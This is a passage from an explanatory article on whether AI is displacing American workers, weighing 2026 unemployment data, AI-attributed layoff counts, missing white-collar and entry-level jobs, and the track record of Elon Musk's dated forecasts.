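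This is correct, and people who say that AI will leave humans with nothing useful to do often overlook it. But the $50 depends on servers staying scarce. If companies build so many that an hour on one is worth only $20, the most anyone will pay the bookkeeper is $2 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that some wage makes her worth hiring, but she may not be able to live on it. Companies are building a lot of servers, and Goldman Sachs puts this year's worldwide capital spending on AI at more than $1 trillion.

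Something like this happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plow, but its work was worth less than its feed and the land that grew it. People need food and land too, and AI's owners might outbid them for land and electricity. Smith takes this danger seriously and suggests that governments could reserve some resources for people.

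Unlike horses, people can also work for one another. If nobody wanted to trade with the machines' owners, a farmer and a barber could go on exchanging food for haircuts, and their standard of living would not have to fall. But they would need a farm and a barbershop, and a barber who rents his shop could lose it to a data center operator who pays more rent.

Musk's two lessons from the human calculators could both be right if jobs change for a decade or two and then run out. But universal high income makes sense only after they run out. If jobs keep changing but never run out, as he told the reporter, most people would still earn wages, and the country would mainly need better help for people between jobs.

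### Unemployment of 4 percent

So far, official statistics look much more consistent with jobs changing than with jobs disappearing. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs that month, while forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000.

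The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, while the payroll figure comes from a separate survey in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. According to the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October, a monthly payroll change must be around 122,000 to be statistically significant. The loss of 6,000 could therefore easily have been a small gain. Even the gap between the result and the forecast is within the survey's usual error.

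Later revisions can also change a month's figure substantially. The Bureau first reported that employers had added 29,000 jobs in September, then raised the figure to 60,000 a month later and cut it to 3,000 in December. The average over the past year is more informative. J News Network puts it at 67,000 jobs a month before November, which is slow growth for an economy of this size.

The unemployment rate fell partly because fewer people were looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Retirement, lower immigration and people giving up on finding work would all have this effect. The monthly change is too small to be statistically significant, and the yearly one is harder to interpret because the Bureau updates its population estimates every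 January.

October's figures allow a check on how many people the headline rate misses. About 6.0 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job:

| Who counts as unemployed, October 2026 | Rate |
|---|---|
| People who looked for work in the past four weeks, or await recall from a layoff | 4.1% |
| Plus the marginally attached, who looked in the past year | 5.1% |
| Plus everyone else outside the labor force who wants a job | 7.4% |

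Only 448,000 people had stopped looking because they believed no job was available for them. The employment-population ratio, a better test of Musk's forecast, was 59.3 percent and had barely changed since January. It was about 61 percent just before the pandemic, and population aging explains much of the difference. If machines had already put large numbers of people out of work, at least one of these measures should have changed sharply.

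Economists disagree about why hiring is so slow. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the November report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said companies were neither hiring nor firing.

Pay data support Long's view. If employers were desperate for workers, they would be offering higher wages, but hourly pay rose by only 3.0 percent over the year, by her account the slowest in more than five years. Prices rose by 3.7 percent over roughly the same period, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 percent less. The slow pay growth suggests weak demand for labor, but AI is only one possible reason, since high interest rates also weaken demand.

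The view of Andrew Husby, of the bank BNP Paribas, is closer to Musk's. He sees an economy that keeps growing with few new jobs because each worker produces more. If AI is behind that, it has so far made workers more productive without putting many of them out of work.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. In the same note, they estimated that the data center boom had raised construction employment by 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, warns against comparing the two figures directly.

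One is a count of layoffs that companies have announced and attributed to AI. An insurer that stops replacing clerks when they retire isn't counted, even if software now does all their work. The count can also include cuts that AI didn't cause, because a chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made them unnecessary. In April, Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a similar count, raised the possibility that AI is taking "the money for those roles" even where it isn't doing the work. For example, a company that dismisses 50 marketers to pay for computing power has cut jobs because of AI but hasn't automated marketing.

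The 319,000 is an estimate of jobs added beyond normal growth. If the building trades that work on data centers had 1 million workers, would normally have grown to 1.05 million, and instead grew to 1.1 million, the estimate would be 50,000. It therefore depends on how much growth is assumed to be normal. Without the data centers, some of the electricians would have been wiring hospitals, and all of them will need other work once the data centers are finished.

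Subtracting one figure from the other would therefore give a meaningless gain of 111,000 jobs. Goldman estimates the net effect with a separate model, which put the loss at about 16,000 jobs a month in the spring and 11,000 by June. The improvement came from data center construction, according to Fortune (2026), and office workers were doing no better. At 11,000 a month, AI would remove 132,000 jobs in a year, less than a tenth of a percent of American employment.

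The 208,000 layoffs average about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month. The monthly count also varies widely. Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of all the cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. Swings that large partly reflect which large companies restructured and how they chose to explain it, rather than changes in AI's ability to replace people.

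The evidence across industries is more persuasive. Goldman finds that parts of the economy with higher AI use have had weaker job growth and higher unemployment, a relationship it calls statistically significant. The weakness shows up in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, where current AI is useful. But computing and publishing companies, which use AI the most, were also among those that hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of them would probably be shrinking even without AI. In an August report, Goldman described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). In a late October memo, it found them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

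Companies may also be waiting for a recession to lay people off. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs has found companies tend to save automation layoffs for downturns, and that he estimates AI could displace one in 11 workers. In good times, a company can use software to handle new business and keep its staff. When sales fall, it has to cut costs, and it may not need to rehire the people it laid off when sales recover. If Briggs is right, 4 percent unemployment in a boom is a poor guide to how many jobs AI could already do. The payments Musk proposes would then become urgent in the kind of slump that could set off Fisher's debt spiral.

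### The missing office jobs

Companies can shrink without firing anyone, so some researchers look for jobs that never appeared. In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes their report as concluding that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

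The researchers got the 1.5 million figure by extending the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present. On that path there would now be about 33.4 million jobs, but there are about 31.9 million.

Small changes to the trend make a large difference over nearly seven years. If the trend had been 0.3 percentage points a year faster, there should now be about 34.1 million jobs and the gap would be 2.2 million. If it had been 0.6 points slower, the gap would almost disappear. Estimates also vary with the method. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gave a gap of 2.3 million in February, based on hiring from 2010 to 2019. Those years make a steep baseline because the economy was recovering from a deep recession. Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, puts the gap at 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*.

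White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That is unusual outside a recession, and these figures don't depend on a trend line.

AI isn't the only possible cause. The Fed raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made it expensive to finance software companies and left mortgage departments with less work. Employers had also hired far more office staff during the pandemic than they needed. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers themselves mention both explanations.

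Levanon replies that a gap with a temporary cause should close over time, but this one keeps widening in very different office industries. Those industries are also producing more with fewer people. He doesn't claim this proves AI is the only cause. The timing counts against AI as the sole explanation, because the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganized work around it.

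Recent official data also complicate his case. By October 2026, professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs from a low point a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The category includes security guards, cleaners and temporary workers, so it covers much more than office work, but companies also hired in professional, scientific and technical services. The information industry, which includes software publishing, was still losing jobs. AI may well have contributed to the missing 1.5 million, but nobody has separated its share from that of other causes.

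### Young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is replacing people concerns those at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with jobs in which it can do few, such as nursing aide.

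From late 2022 to the summer of 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to workers of the same age in the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. According to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, a Stanford study from August 2026 found a larger effect, with young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations about 19 percent below its expected level.

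The 2025 study deals fairly well with one of the rival explanations, because the researchers compared workers inside the same company at the same time. If high interest rates make a bank cut every kind of job by a tenth, junior programmers and junior receptionists are affected equally, so the cut doesn't change the comparison between them. The method is less able to rule out causes that affect programmers in particular. For example, if companies hired too many junior programmers in 2021, they would hire fewer in 2023 whether or not AI could write code.

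In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard used data on 62 million workers to compare companies that had adopted AI with those that had not. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, while senior employment kept growing. The adopters mostly hired fewer juniors and rarely fired them. Companies that adopt AI may differ in other ways, but the result fits both the Stanford finding and the missing office jobs.

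Job advertisements show a smaller shift in the same direction. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI is best at what people learn from books, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late. If this is right, the damage could spread slowly, because junior staff become senior staff by doing routine work. A company that hires no junior staff today will have to find experienced people elsewhere in ten years, and companies can't all do that by poaching from their rivals.

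Yale University's Budget Lab, by contrast, found little sign of disruption in the labor market as a whole. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. Their index is the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix. If a town goes from 50 percent clerks, 30 percent nurses and 20 percent drivers to 45, 34 and 21 percent, the index is 5 percent, because 5 in every 100 workers would have to switch to clerical work to restore the old mix.

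"Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market", a Yale Budget Lab paper from October 2025, found that AI had not yet discernibly disrupted the American labor market as a whole. Almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT.

The Yale and Stanford findings can both be correct. If young people in highly exposed occupations are one worker in 50, a 19 percent drop in their number affects fewer than four workers in 1,000. Even if all of them moved to other occupations, the Yale index would rise by less than half a point. The index also would not change if automation reduced every occupation equally, or lowered pay without changing anyone's job. It is a good test of whether AI has transformed work for most people, and in 2025 AI had not. The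 Stanford study is more relevant to young people who can't find a first job in an exposed occupation such as programming.

None of this evidence shows the total replacement Musk described in February, though it isn't reassuring either. AI appears to be taking over people's tasks in a few occupations, and the effect is mostly that employers are slower to hire. Under the task model, new tasks and extra output should eventually help workers. They already do in construction, but people who lose office jobs seldom get those construction jobs.

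### Which of Musk's forecasts have failed

Musk attaches dates to many of his predictions, so some of them can already be checked. Those that have failed so far are mainly about robots. In July 2024 he wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots in low production for its own use in 2025, and hopefully in high production for other companies in 2026. In March 2025 he told employees that Tesla hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. Tesla fell far short, and in January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and not yet doing much useful work in the factories.

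The next deadline, for the "digital human emulation" he described to Patel, is weeks away. Meeting it requires AI that can do anything a person can do with a computer, so one ordinary desk job that AI couldn't do unaided would be enough to miss it. AI has become much better at computer work this year, but no company has shown a system that meets this standard.

Employment figures can't settle the matter, because companies take years to reorganize. Only 25.0 percent of American workplaces use AI, according to the census survey that Goldman cites. A fair test would give the AI a random selection of remote jobs for several months, with the same software, instructions and managers as the people who normally do them. Musk has not proposed a test, so he could easily declare success on a weaker one.

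In December 2025 he also predicted double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months, which means by June 2027 at the latest. American growth was 3.4 percent in the latest quarter, so it would have to triple in about half a year. It last reached double digits in the summer of 2020, when the economy was recovering from a collapse.

Musk forecast deflation by about November 2028. Prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to September, faster than when he made the forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that consumer prices rose 0.6 percent in September alone, while average hourly pay rose 0.1 percent.

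By Musk's rule, prices would fall only if output grew faster than the money supply, which is growing by 5.7 percent a year. The American economy has grown that fast in only one year since 1984. That was 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, and prices rose by about 7 percent because people were spending their savings. Faster growth alone would therefore not be enough to make prices fall.

Prices could also fall in 2028 and still be higher than when Musk made the forecast. If they rise by 4 percent in the first year and 3 percent in the second, they would have to fall by 6.6 percent in the third to return to their original level.

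| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 Optimus robots in a year | March 2025 | End of 2025 | Failed |
| High production of Optimus for other companies | July 2024 | 2026 | Failed, now expected around the end of 2027 |
| "Digital human emulation" solved | February 2026 | End of 2026 | Not met, with less than four weeks left |
| Double-digit economic growth | December 2025 | By June 2027 | Not yet due, growth is 3.4% |
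| Large-scale Optimus production | December 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Not yet due, early production has begun |
| Output outgrows money and prices fall | November 2025 | About November 2028 | Not yet due, prices are rising by 3.7% a year or more |
| Work becomes optional | November 2025 | 2035 to 2045 | Not yet due |
| Economy ten times as large | March 2026 | March 2036 | Not yet due |

Musk's record with self-driving cars suggests that the dates in the later rows may be too early. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its first small paid service in June 2025, in Austin, with a supervising employee in each car. His prediction was at least five years too early, and the service was far smaller than he had promised. Delays like this don't show that robots will never do most work, but a 45-year-old clerk should not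 plan her savings around his dates.
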